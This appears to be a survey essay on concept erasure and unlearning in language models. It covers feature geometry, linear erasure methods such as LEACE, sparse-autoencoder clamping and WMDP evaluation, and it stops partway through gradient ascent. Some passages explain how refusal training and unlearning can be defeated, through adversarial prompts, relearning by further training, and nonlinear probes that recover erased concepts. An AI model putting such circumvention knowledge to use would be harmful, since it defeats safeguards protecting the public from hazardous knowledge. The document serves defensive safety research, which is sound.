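# How to tell whether a concept has been fully erased from a model when related concepts lie far apart in its feature space

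## Concepts, feature directions and two kinds of distance

Concept erasure is the removal of a chosen concept from a trained AI model. The concept can be any topic or property that people can name, such as anthrax or a painter's style. In practice, researchers treat it as a set of facts or examples. Interest in erasure comes largely from safety concerns. Language models learn both useful and dangerous knowledge, and often the same knowledge is both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help one person make a vaccine and another design a deadly pathogen.

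Suppose a developer makes a language model forget one pathogen. The model used to answer most questions about it correctly and now does no better than guessing, but it still answers questions about a closely related pathogen as well as before. That is fine if the developer wanted to remove only the first pathogen, but it achieves very little if the aim was to stop the model from helping with a class of weapons. Real methods behave similarly. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology from a language model, and for most of them accuracy on neighbouring topics stayed well above accuracy on the benchmark questions.

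The pathogen the developer wanted to remove is the target concept. Its relative is an adjacent concept, meaning one close to the target in meaning. An adjacent concept is hazardous if it should also be removed and benign if it should stay. Completeness is the degree to which an erasure removes everything the developer wanted gone. Many methods and tests rely on the assumption that removing a target also removes the hazardous concepts adjacent to it. Whether it does depends on where the model represents those concepts, and concepts that are close in meaning may be far apart inside the model.

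### How a model represents a concept

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, this list commonly has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Much research on the inside of models starts from the linear representation hypothesis: each concept has its own direction in that space, and the activations are roughly a sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

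h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)·wₙ

Here h(x) stands for the activations on input x, each w is a feature direction, and each ρ(x) is the strength of that concept in x. For a French sentence about a dog, the activations are roughly the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction, plus much else. The hypothesis fits many concepts well, though nobody has shown that it covers everything a model represents.

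Feature space is the space of activations in which feature directions lie. Researchers usually compare two of these directions by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. In a plane, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that this measure shows whether two features write in similar directions, but not whether they are ever active on the same words or whether one affects the other.

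Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three that are 120 degrees apart, each pair with a cosine of -0.5. If the first concept is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, the readings along the three directions are 1, -0.5 and -0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which a network can remove by setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks already do. If two concepts are present, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and -1, so the positive readings are weaker but still identify which concepts are present. Prieto and colleagues add that interference can help when concepts tend to occur together (a text that mentions December probably also mentions Christmas), so a model can benefit somewhat from placing related concepts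 close together.

One way to find these directions is to train a probe, a small predictor that detects a concept from the activations. Given activations from a thousand passages, half of them about anthrax, the probe learns a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, and the weights together form a direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

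A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labelled examples, that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its encoder determines which directions are active and how strongly, and its decoder stores the directions themselves. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the decoder vector as the concept's direction and the encoder as a rule for when that direction is active.

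Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, describe one such entry, feature 9163 in the ninth layer of a small Google model. It fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One test question was about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the model correctly chose the option about selective pressure from human activity. Setting the feature to zero whenever it fired had no effect. Forcing it down to about -20 made the model choose a wrong option with a probability above 0.99, and the change held in 19 of the 24 orderings of the options. A single direction can therefore strongly affect a single answer, but this one stands for something like "selective pressure", which is not a pathogen or a dangerous topic. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds do not match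 one to one with the concepts that people want to erase.

The choice between sparse autoencoders and individual neurons is also unsettled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in one type of layer give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do. This counts against the usual argument for sparse autoencoders, which is that a model's individual neurons are too muddled to interpret.

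### Why nearly perpendicular directions are normal

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions that have nothing to do with each other are almost always close to perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a short derivation. Take two random directions u and v of length 1 in d dimensions, and rotate the axes until u lies along the first one, which changes no angle. The cosine between u and v is now simply the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero, and its typical size is

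1/√d, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or about 0.016.

That puts the two directions within about one degree of a right angle. Larger departures are rare. In a simulation at the width of Llama 3.1 70B, which has roughly twice as many dimensions, *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that 99.9% of random pairs had a cosine similarity between -0.036 and 0.036. At 4,096 dimensions, the same share would fall between about -0.05 and 0.05.

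This makes superposition workable. Only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. If fifty unrelated concepts are present at strength 1, together they typically shift the reading of another concept by √50/64, or about 0.11, which is easy to tell apart from a true reading of 1.

It also changes how one should interpret a measured cosine. Suppose the directions for anthrax and smallpox had a cosine of 0.02. Chance alone produces values like that, so it would not show that the model had pushed the two apart, only that the angle does not reflect their related meanings. A cosine of 0.3 is nineteen times the typical chance value, even though it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. The calculation assumes vectors centred on zero, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states the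 result for vectors without a dominant shared mean. If every vector were the sum of the same shared part and an individual part of equal length, any two unrelated vectors would have a cosine of about 0.5.

### Erasure, unlearning and refusal

The literature uses "concept erasure" and "unlearning" loosely, and the two overlap. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes unlearning as making a trained model forget specific training data or concepts, and concept erasure as removing attributes from a model's representations or behaviour. A workable distinction is that concept erasure removes a concept from activations or outputs, while unlearning changes the trained model so that it no longer has the chosen knowledge or ability. Farrell and colleagues' intervention counts as erasure but not unlearning, because it altered activations while the model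 ran and, as they note, the weights (the numbers fixed in training) still contained the original knowledge.

In trained refusal, by contrast, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests without expecting it to lose the knowledge. A user who gets no answer can't easily tell which of the three is responsible. *ConceptGuard* (2026) calls it contested whether unlearning is more robust than refusal training. It notes that adversarial prompts can get around refusal training, but further training can also undo much of the effect of a leading unlearning method. Researchers call it relearning when further training brings back what a model had seemed to lose.

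### Forget sets, retain sets and WMDP

A developer needs two sets of examples to make a model unlearn something. The forget set contains the material the model should lose, and the retain set contains the material it should keep. A typical method trains on both at once, using one term in the training objective to disrupt the model on the forget set and another to limit changes on the retain set.

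The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. The biology questions range from the history of bioweapons to research on enhanced pathogens and viral vectors. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, and the chemistry questions run from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

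Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would spread it, so Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. They reasoned, for example, that unlearning research on enhanced pathogens would also unlearn much of what it takes to develop novel viruses. The benchmark thus assumes that unlearning carries over to closely related concepts. To check this, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that the proxy works for hazardous concepts close to the public questions. But the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones, so the check provides little evidence about more distant hazardous concepts.

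A separate problem is that the forget set, the texts supplied for unlearning, may not contain the knowledge being tested. *SHRED* (2026) searched these texts for a distinctive word from each correct answer. It found the word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidences. Word matching can also miss facts that a text teaches in other words. Still, *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget set. If so, a high score after unlearning may come from gaps in the forget set as much as from a weak method.

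Retain sets cause the opposite problem, the loss of related knowledge that the model should keep. Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia text as their retain set because texts on biology and computing tended to restore what the model had just unlearned. The model kept its college biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, which were not meant to be removed. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) conclude that the retain set determines what a model effectively forgets. For one target, the 1986 Challenger disaster, they define sixteen tiers of material to keep, starting with other facts about the same shuttle, then the shuttle Columbia and its own disaster, then other accidents and missions. If the retain set omits the closest tiers, unlearning can destroy that knowledge too.

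### Semantic and geometric distance

Tiers like these measure semantic distance, which is how far apart two concepts are in meaning according to people, a knowledge base or a separate text-embedding model (a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists). Rinberg and colleagues rank Wikipedia articles by this kind of similarity. For influenza B virus, influenza A is in roughly the top ten, rhinovirus is between ranks 50 and 100, herd immunity is between 250 and 500, and the articles beyond 500 are on subjects such as films and database software. The measure sometimes fails. For example, the nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, the herbicide, is a music album of the same name. But when crowd workers compared a topic from the top ten with one from far down the list, they agreed with the ranking about which was closer 85 to 97% of the time.

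Such a ranking can be used to measure how far an intervention's effects spread. Rinberg and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy after the intervention from its accuracy before, average the difference over all concepts at a given semantic distance from the target, and plot these averages against distance as a ripple curve.

Geometric distance is how far apart the feature directions of two concepts are inside the model under study. It is easily confused with semantic distance because both are often given as a cosine, but geometric distance is calculated from the studied model's own feature directions. A cosine between two Wikipedia articles in a separate embedding model is a semantic distance, whatever the language model does with those topics internally. The two measures can disagree. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) found that grouping features by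 similar written descriptions gave different neighbourhoods from grouping them by similar directions. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity was a moderate 0.42.

The distinction matters most for an erasure that acts locally, changing activations along the target's direction and directions close to it. If an erasure flattened activations along the target's direction alone, a concept whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the target would lose 64% of its squared length. At the chance value of 1/64, it would lose one part in 4,096, which would have almost no effect on the model. Actual unlearning methods are less tidy, but many are somewhat local. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that retained examples lost more when they were closer to the forget set in the model's own representations.

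| Meaning | Feature space | What a local erasure does to the other concept |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Removes or damages it: right if it is hazardous, a loss if it is benign |
| Close | Far | Leaves it: a gap if it is hazardous, right if it is benign |
| Far | Close | Damages it, although nobody would think to test it |
| Far | Far | Leaves it, as intended |

The pathogen case at the start would fall in the second row if the two pathogens' directions were far apart. In the third row, evaluators can miss damage to a concept that is close only in feature space, because they choose what to test by meaning.

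### Erasing too little and erasing too much

An erasure removes too little if it leaves hazardous adjacent concepts in the model, and too much if it also removes benign ones. Peleg and colleagues use the terms under-forgetting and over-forgetting, but their under-forgetting covers only target facts that resurface when a question is rephrased or asked indirectly.

Research on image generators has the clearest examples of both failures. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) separates the target from harmful co-occurring concepts, which should also be erased, and benign ones, which should stay. It reports that erasing Van Gogh often removes the model's ability to draw stars. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) documents the opposite failure, in which the methods it tested removed the target and its close variants but left more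 distant variants that should also have been erased. Even the better methods left about one in four recoverable.

Reducing one error can increase the other. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) compared methods on five targets, including "horse". One method scored 99.8 out of 100 for erasing the target but only 18.0 for preserving neighbours such as donkeys and zebras. Another scored 85.1 for preserving neighbours, but indirect prompts, such as a request for a jockey, still brought the erased concept back 24.5% of the time. These figures come from image generators and don't apply to language models, which are built differently, but the loss of introductory virology that Li and colleagues reported shows the same trade-off.

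Someone has to decide which adjacent concepts count as hazardous, because measurement can't determine this. Li and colleagues want to remove the neighbours of weapons knowledge, while Peleg and colleagues want to keep every fact outside the target. A neighbour that survives is a failure by the first standard but a success by the second, so a claim of complete erasure means little until someone has written down what was supposed to be erased.

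Researchers disagree about when a concept on that list counts as fully erased. One view is that erasure is complete when nobody can read the concept from the model's activations. Another is that only behaviour matters, so erasure is complete when the model fails every question about the concept, however it is phrased. A third is that erasure is a matter of degree, and is complete when restoring the concept takes as much data and training as teaching it to a model that never knew it.

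## The view that erasure is complete when the concept cannot be read from the activations

The best argument for judging erasure by the activations is that everything a language model computes after a given layer depends on the activations at that layer. If those activations carry no information about a concept, the later layers' outputs can't carry any either, however a question is worded. A proof that the activations carry no such information therefore covers every possible question, including those that nobody thought to put in a test. This view is also the only one of the three supported by theorems.

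The theorems depend on which probes are allowed. Nobody can check every way of extracting a concept from thousands of numbers, so researchers fix a class of probes and test whether any of them beats guessing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call a concept guarded against a class of probes if none of them predicts it better than always guessing the most common label. Most of the work is on linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, because the mathematics is easier and because, if concepts are directions, a weighted sum is a natural way for the model itself to extract them.

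### Removing directions one at a time

Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe for the concept. INLP then subtracts from every activation vector its component along the direction of the probe's weights, so the probe gives the same answer on every input. It trains a new probe on what is left, removes that direction too, and repeats until no new probe beats guessing. The main test was on gender in GloVe, an older system that gives each English word one fixed vector. Before the edit, a linear probe separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, a linear probe was right 49.3% of the time.

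Why so many rounds? Let Δ be the difference between the average vectors of the two groups, and let w have length 1. After INLP removes w, the averages still differ by

Δ − (w·Δ)w,

which is zero only if w points exactly along Δ. A trained probe seldom does, because it also takes account of how widely each group is scattered in each direction. Each round therefore tends to leave part of the difference behind for the next probe to find. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but that number may owe more to the method than to gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed the difference between the averages in a single projection. This protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on one standard test of biased word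 associations.

RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), sets the number of directions in advance and turns the search for them into a game. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here θ denotes the weights of a linear probe, P is a projection that removes k directions, and ℓ is the probe's error on example n, which has activations xₙ and label yₙ. The algorithm alternates between adjusting θ to lower the error and adjusting P to raise it. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages and converts the result into a true projection at the end.

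### LEACE and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search with a formula. Their definition is that activations X linearly guard the labels Z if no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whichever convex loss one uses (squared error and cross-entropy are both convex). They proved that this holds exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every label. It also holds exactly when every entry of the activations has zero covariance with every label:

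Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]) = 0 for all i and j.

A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average activation, the probe's average output is therefore the same for each of them. With a convex loss, variation around that output cannot lower the expected loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference has a lower expected loss than the constant prediction.

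The covariances form a matrix Σ with one column per label. A linear map P changes it to PΣ, so the edited activations guard the concept exactly when PΣ = 0. Many maps satisfy this. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

x′ = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean μ from the activations x, then applies W, which rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions. Π keeps only the part in directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result, which is the part of x that a linear probe could use, from x.

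The formula also shows why the edit is small. Each example has exactly one label, so its label entries add up to 1 and the columns of Σ add up to zero. With k labels, at most k − 1 columns are independent, so LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions, or at most one for a yes-or-no concept. Belrose and colleagues tested this on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, an early language model with 768 dimensions per layer. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in twenty rounds, and a linear probe could still predict tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

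Linearly erasing a concept at one layer doesn't guarantee that it stays erased at the next, because the layers are not linear and may rebuild what a linear probe could not detect. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted and applied LEACE at every layer in turn, each time on the activations that the earlier edits had produced. Removing part-of-speech information from a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters raised its error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model does rely on this information. An older method that also equalises the class averages raised the error to 3.24, worse than predicting from token frequencies alone, which shows that two edits with the same linear guarantee can do very different amounts of damage to everything else in the model.

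### What projection does to an adjacent concept

The theorem covers the concept that somebody labelled. If the labels mark passages about anthrax, it promises nothing about smallpox, and what happens to smallpox depends on the angle between the two directions. Let v be the target's direction and u the adjacent concept's, both of length 1, with cosine r = u·v. A plain projection removes the component along v, so u becomes u − rv. The squared length of what is left is

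|u − rv|² = 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, start from the same identity and ask how much a linear map must amplify to remove v but leave u unchanged. Write u as rv + √(1 − r²)·n, where n has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. If the map P sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged, then √(1 − r²)·Pn = u, so P must stretch n by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is the least amplification any such map can have.

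| Cosine r | Squared length left after projection | Stretch needed to keep the adjacent concept intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |

If an adjacent concept's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the erased direction, the erasure barely changes it. Even at a cosine of 0.9, the projection leaves a hazardous neighbour with 0.44 of its original length, and a newly trained probe can compensate by multiplying its reading by 2.3. Other features and noise will make that reading less reliable, and the model's later layers, which are not retrained, may respond more weakly. But the projection completely hides the neighbour from a linear probe only if the two directions are identical or exactly opposite.

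A map that removes the target completely can preserve a benign neighbour at 0.9 only if it more than doubles some other part of the activations. If the map amplifies nothing, it must move that neighbour by at least 56% of its length, according to a more general bound from Samanta and colleagues.

They also tested the extreme case in small networks that compress sixteen features into four numbers, with features A and B in exactly opposite directions. They measured detection of B by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the feature scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. LEACE reduced the AUROC for B from 0.853 to 0.502, and the squared error on A more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.044. Suppressing B's output instead left A unharmed, but this doesn't show that the network no longer represents B.

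Removing more directions affects more neighbouring concepts, which is the practical reason to keep an edit small. If a projection removes several perpendicular directions, a neighbouring concept's direction loses a share of its squared length equal to the sum of its squared cosines with them. An unrelated direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with each removed direction, so it loses m/d of its squared length on average when m of d dimensions are removed. That is 47% for the 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions that INLP removes, and about 2% for 17 dimensions.

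Length is only a proxy for whether the neighbouring concept can still be read, which Pont and Garth (2026) measure directly in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They score a concept by how much a fitted probe improves on the best constant guess, then erase another concept with LEACE. The interference is the fraction of the score that is lost, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 gives an interference of 0.25. Interference can depend on which of the two concepts is erased. For example, erasing "anthrax" might interfere less with reading "pathogen" than erasing "pathogen" does with reading "anthrax".

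### Probes that are not linear

After a concept has been erased against linear probes, other probes can still recover much of it. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to reduce a linear probe for gender to chance, then trained a one-hidden-layer neural network on the same vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same on a larger scale. They applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, linear probes for the erased attribute averaged an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

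*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example with four points, two in each group, where LEACE gives the groups the same average but a curved boundary still separates them. For instance, after the edit one group might sit at −1 and 1 on a line and the other at −2 and 2. Both groups average zero, so no linear probe can separate them, but a probe that uses distance from zero can.

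That work defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited activations X′ and the concept Z, written I(X′; Z) = 0. No probe of any kind can then do better than guessing. Perfect erasure also limits what can survive:

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The edited activations can keep at most the information that X contains beyond the concept. If X is equally likely to be any of four vectors, two per group, it contains two bits of information, one of which identifies the group. A perfect eraser can keep the other bit by mapping the first vector of each group to one point and the second vector of each group to another.

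The proof assumes a finite set of possible activation vectors, none of which occurs in more than one group. Reaching the limit also requires that the groups have the same probabilities up to reordering. When they don't, perfect erasure is still possible but preserves less information. Real activations are continuous, so the method has to estimate their distribution, which the paper acknowledges may be difficult with little data. I think a bigger problem for language models is that mutual information ignores geometry. If the vectors are equally likely, any one-to-one matching between the groups reaches the limit, even one that ignores meaning, and a model's later layers could probably do little with the result.

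*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that stays closer to the original activations. LEOPARD is still an orthogonal projection, but it is trained to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. The training objective compares how similar vectors are within each group with how similar they are across groups. With its similarity function, the true difference is zero only if the distributions coincide. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Because training might still leave the averages slightly different, one version first applies a form of LEACE and then searches the remaining d − K + 1 dimensions, where K is the number of labels.

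Saillenfest and Lemberger report that LEOPARD achieves state-of-the-art removal of gender and race from word vectors, biographies and tweets. LEOPARD aims at a stronger condition than LEACE, but nothing guarantees that training reaches it, and each extra dimension it removes also removes more information about neighbouring concepts. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

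### Concepts that leak within groups

A linear guarantee can also hold for a whole collection of texts but fail for part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be unreadable across all biographies but readable among those of nurses. This matters for dangerous knowledge because someone looking for it would look within such subsets.

Suppose LEACE has erased the label "about anthrax" from a large mixed collection. The average for the anthrax passages, a, now equals the average for all the others. If 1% of those others are about different pathogens, with average p, and the rest are about everything else, with average o, then

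a = 0.01p + 0.99o, and so p − a = 0.99(p − o).

Anthrax passages now differ from other pathogen passages by 99% of the distance between pathogens and everyday topics. A linear probe restricted to pathogen texts can therefore still detect the concept, because the anthrax passages no longer resemble the other pathogen texts. The gap closes only if p = o, in which case a linear probe could no longer distinguish other pathogens from everyday topics by their averages.

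He and colleagues prove more generally that when the erased label is statistically associated with a second label, an edit cannot guard the first both overall and within each group of the second unless it also destroys the linear signal for the second. Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The label to erase was whether a chest tube was present, which reveals past treatment, and the label to keep was whether the lung had collapsed. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

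After LEACE, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. Much of the remaining signal was nonlinear, since a linear probe reached only 0.606. Two other checks made the erasure look complete. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, and on new images the best probe without access to the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 achieved by guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone.

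The edit also lowered a linear probe's score for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, because the average difference between images with and without tubes is partly the difference between collapsed and healthy lungs. Erasure can therefore damage a related concept when the two labels occur together in the data, whatever the angle between the concepts. Something similar could happen if a developer labelled papers on dangerous pathogens as the target and encyclopedia text as everything else, since the averages of those two sets also differ in general biology.

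SPLINCE, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), tries to prevent this loss by requiring LEACE's edit to leave the covariance between the activations and a chosen second label unchanged. As He and colleagues point out, SPLINCE still removes the same single direction as LEACE for a yes-or-no concept, so a linear probe retrained after the edit does about equally well with either method. In the X-ray test the two differed by at most 0.009. The choice could matter more inside a language model, where the later layers stay fixed. Because SPLINCE preserves the second label's linear signal while removing the first label's only across the dataset as a whole, it necessarily leaks the first label within groups.

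As an alternative, He and colleagues equalise the averages within each group and give up the overall guarantee. This restored the lung probe's score to 0.865. Detection of the tube within groups hardly changed, at 0.767, because the nonlinear part remained.

None of these experiments involved anything like a body of dangerous knowledge. Gender, parts of speech and chest tubes are properties of an input that a person can label, and erasing such a label stops a linear probe from detecting which inputs have the property. Knowledge of how a pathogen spreads, however, is in the model's weights, and a label such as "this passage is about anthrax" marks only the occasions on which the model might use it. Belrose and colleagues ask for experiments on much narrower concepts than parts of speech, with tests of whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

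### Clamping sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the need for labels, because they supply a list of directions, but the developer still has to choose which ones to suppress. To make this choice, Farrell and colleagues (2024) ran a sparse autoencoder on a forget set of papers related to bioweapons and a retain set of encyclopedia text, and counted how often each feature fired on each set. They discarded every feature that fired on more than about 1% of the retain set, ranked the others by how often they fired on the forget set, and took the top 10, 20 or 50 from a list of about 16,000. Whenever a chosen feature fired, they clamped it to a fixed negative value.

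The clamped value had to be negative, as in their single-feature experiment. Clamping ten to twenty features removed a significant share of the model's correct answers to the biology questions in WMDP. It harmed performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU, the retraining method Li and colleagues published with the benchmark, but it harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to improve a great deal.

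Two groups improved the intervention in 2025. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues chose features by contrasting hazardous biology with safe biology. One variant, Clamp Prime, clamped a feature only when it exceeded a small threshold. The other, Refusal Clamp, used the biology features only as a trigger. When any of them fired strongly enough, it forced a single different feature, whose automatic description mentioned refusal, to a large negative value.

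Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, decide once per text whether to clamp features. They score features by their squared activation on the forget and retain sets, keep those with the highest forget-to-retain ratios, and from these choose the ones most active on the forget set. For each new input, they compute the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which at least one chosen feature fires. If this share is higher than for 95% of retain texts, they clamp all the chosen features on every token; otherwise they leave the text alone. They call this method dynamic, in contrast to Farrell and colleagues' static clamping, which reacts to each token separately.

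| Questions used | Method | WMDP biology accuracy | Accuracy on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| All | RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| All | Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| All | Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| Only those first answered correctly in every order | No edit | 100% | 100% |
| Only those first answered correctly in every order | Static clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
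| Only those first answered correctly in every order | RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Only those first answered correctly in every order | Dynamic clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The upper four rows are Khoriaty and colleagues' results and the lower four are Muhamed and colleagues'. The two sets are not comparable because the second includes only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Within each set, clamping now removes more than RMU does, and dynamic clamping does so with almost no loss on general subjects. This reverses the 2024 conclusion, at least for small models and this kind of test. But the general subjects in Muhamed and colleagues' biology test were history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the 99.3% is little evidence of what happened to harmless virology knowledge.

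It is also doubtful whether clamping is erasure in this section's sense. Setting a feature to zero would remove it from the activations, but that edit did not change the answers. Forcing it to a large negative value adds a strong signal to the activations exactly when the text is about the target, which should make the target easier for a probe to read. The successful versions seem to work by detecting the target and then disrupting the model. Refusal Clamp doesn't even disrupt a biology feature. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the chosen features' directions with random ones, the unlearning became much weaker in one model but was just as strong in the other.

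This matters for the features that the selection misses. A sparse autoencoder writes the activations as

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each f is a feature's strength, each v its direction, b a constant and ε the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Clamping changes the chosen terms. If the rest of the sum stays as it was, any hazardous information in the other features or in ε is still there at that layer. Other directions feel the edit only in proportion to their cosine with the clamped one. Forcing a feature from 10 down to −20 moves the reading along a direction with cosine 0.5 by 15, but along a direction with cosine 0.02 by only 0.6.

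The selection rules are likely to miss some relevant features. A feature for general virology may carry much of the hazardous knowledge but fail the retain-set test because it also fires often on harmless text. A feature for one rare pathogen may fire on only one token in ten thousand, even in the forget set, so it ranks far below broad features that fire on one in a hundred. A pathogen missing from the forget set adds nothing to the count.

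Missed features may still become unusable, since a large enough disruption can stop the later layers from working properly whatever else the activations contain. But the disruption happens only when the detector fires. A question about a missed pathogen may still trigger the detector if it uses enough general vocabulary from the forget set. If it doesn't, dynamic clamping leaves the activations unchanged, and the model answers as it did before.

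## The view that erasure is complete when the model fails every question on the concept

Clamping can stop a model from answering questions about a concept while leaving the concept readable in the activations. On the second view of completeness, stopping the answers is enough. Someone who uses a model through a website or a programming interface sees its text, and sometimes the probabilities of the next words, but never the activations. Li and colleagues score a model's answers for this reason. If no question draws hazardous information out of the model, such a user learns nothing dangerous from it, even if a probe could still find that information in the activations.

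An evaluator can apply this view without knowing whether a concept such as anthrax takes up one direction or fifty in the model's feature space, and can use the same questions on any model, including one whose weights are secret. But a test covers only the questions in it, so failing them all doesn't show that the model would fail every question on the concept. The view also assumes that users can't bring the answers back by retraining the model.

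A model fails four-option questions when it does no better than guessing, or about 25%, not when it scores zero. A model that scored 5% would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them. Ideally, then, the model should answer like one that never learned the concept. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this by training a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then having it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, a second model trained only on the others knows nothing about the ones to be forgotten, so its answers can be used for comparison.

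For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A low ratio means that the model still gives the correct answer more probability. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios differ from those of the model that was not trained on the authors. None of the four unlearning methods they tried was effective. For virology, the same comparison would require retraining a whole language model without the subject, so evaluators usually rely on low scores instead.

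### Making the answers unlikely

Ordinary training raises the probability of each next word in the training texts. Gradient ascent runs that process backwards on the forget set by minimising

L_GA(θ) = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)]

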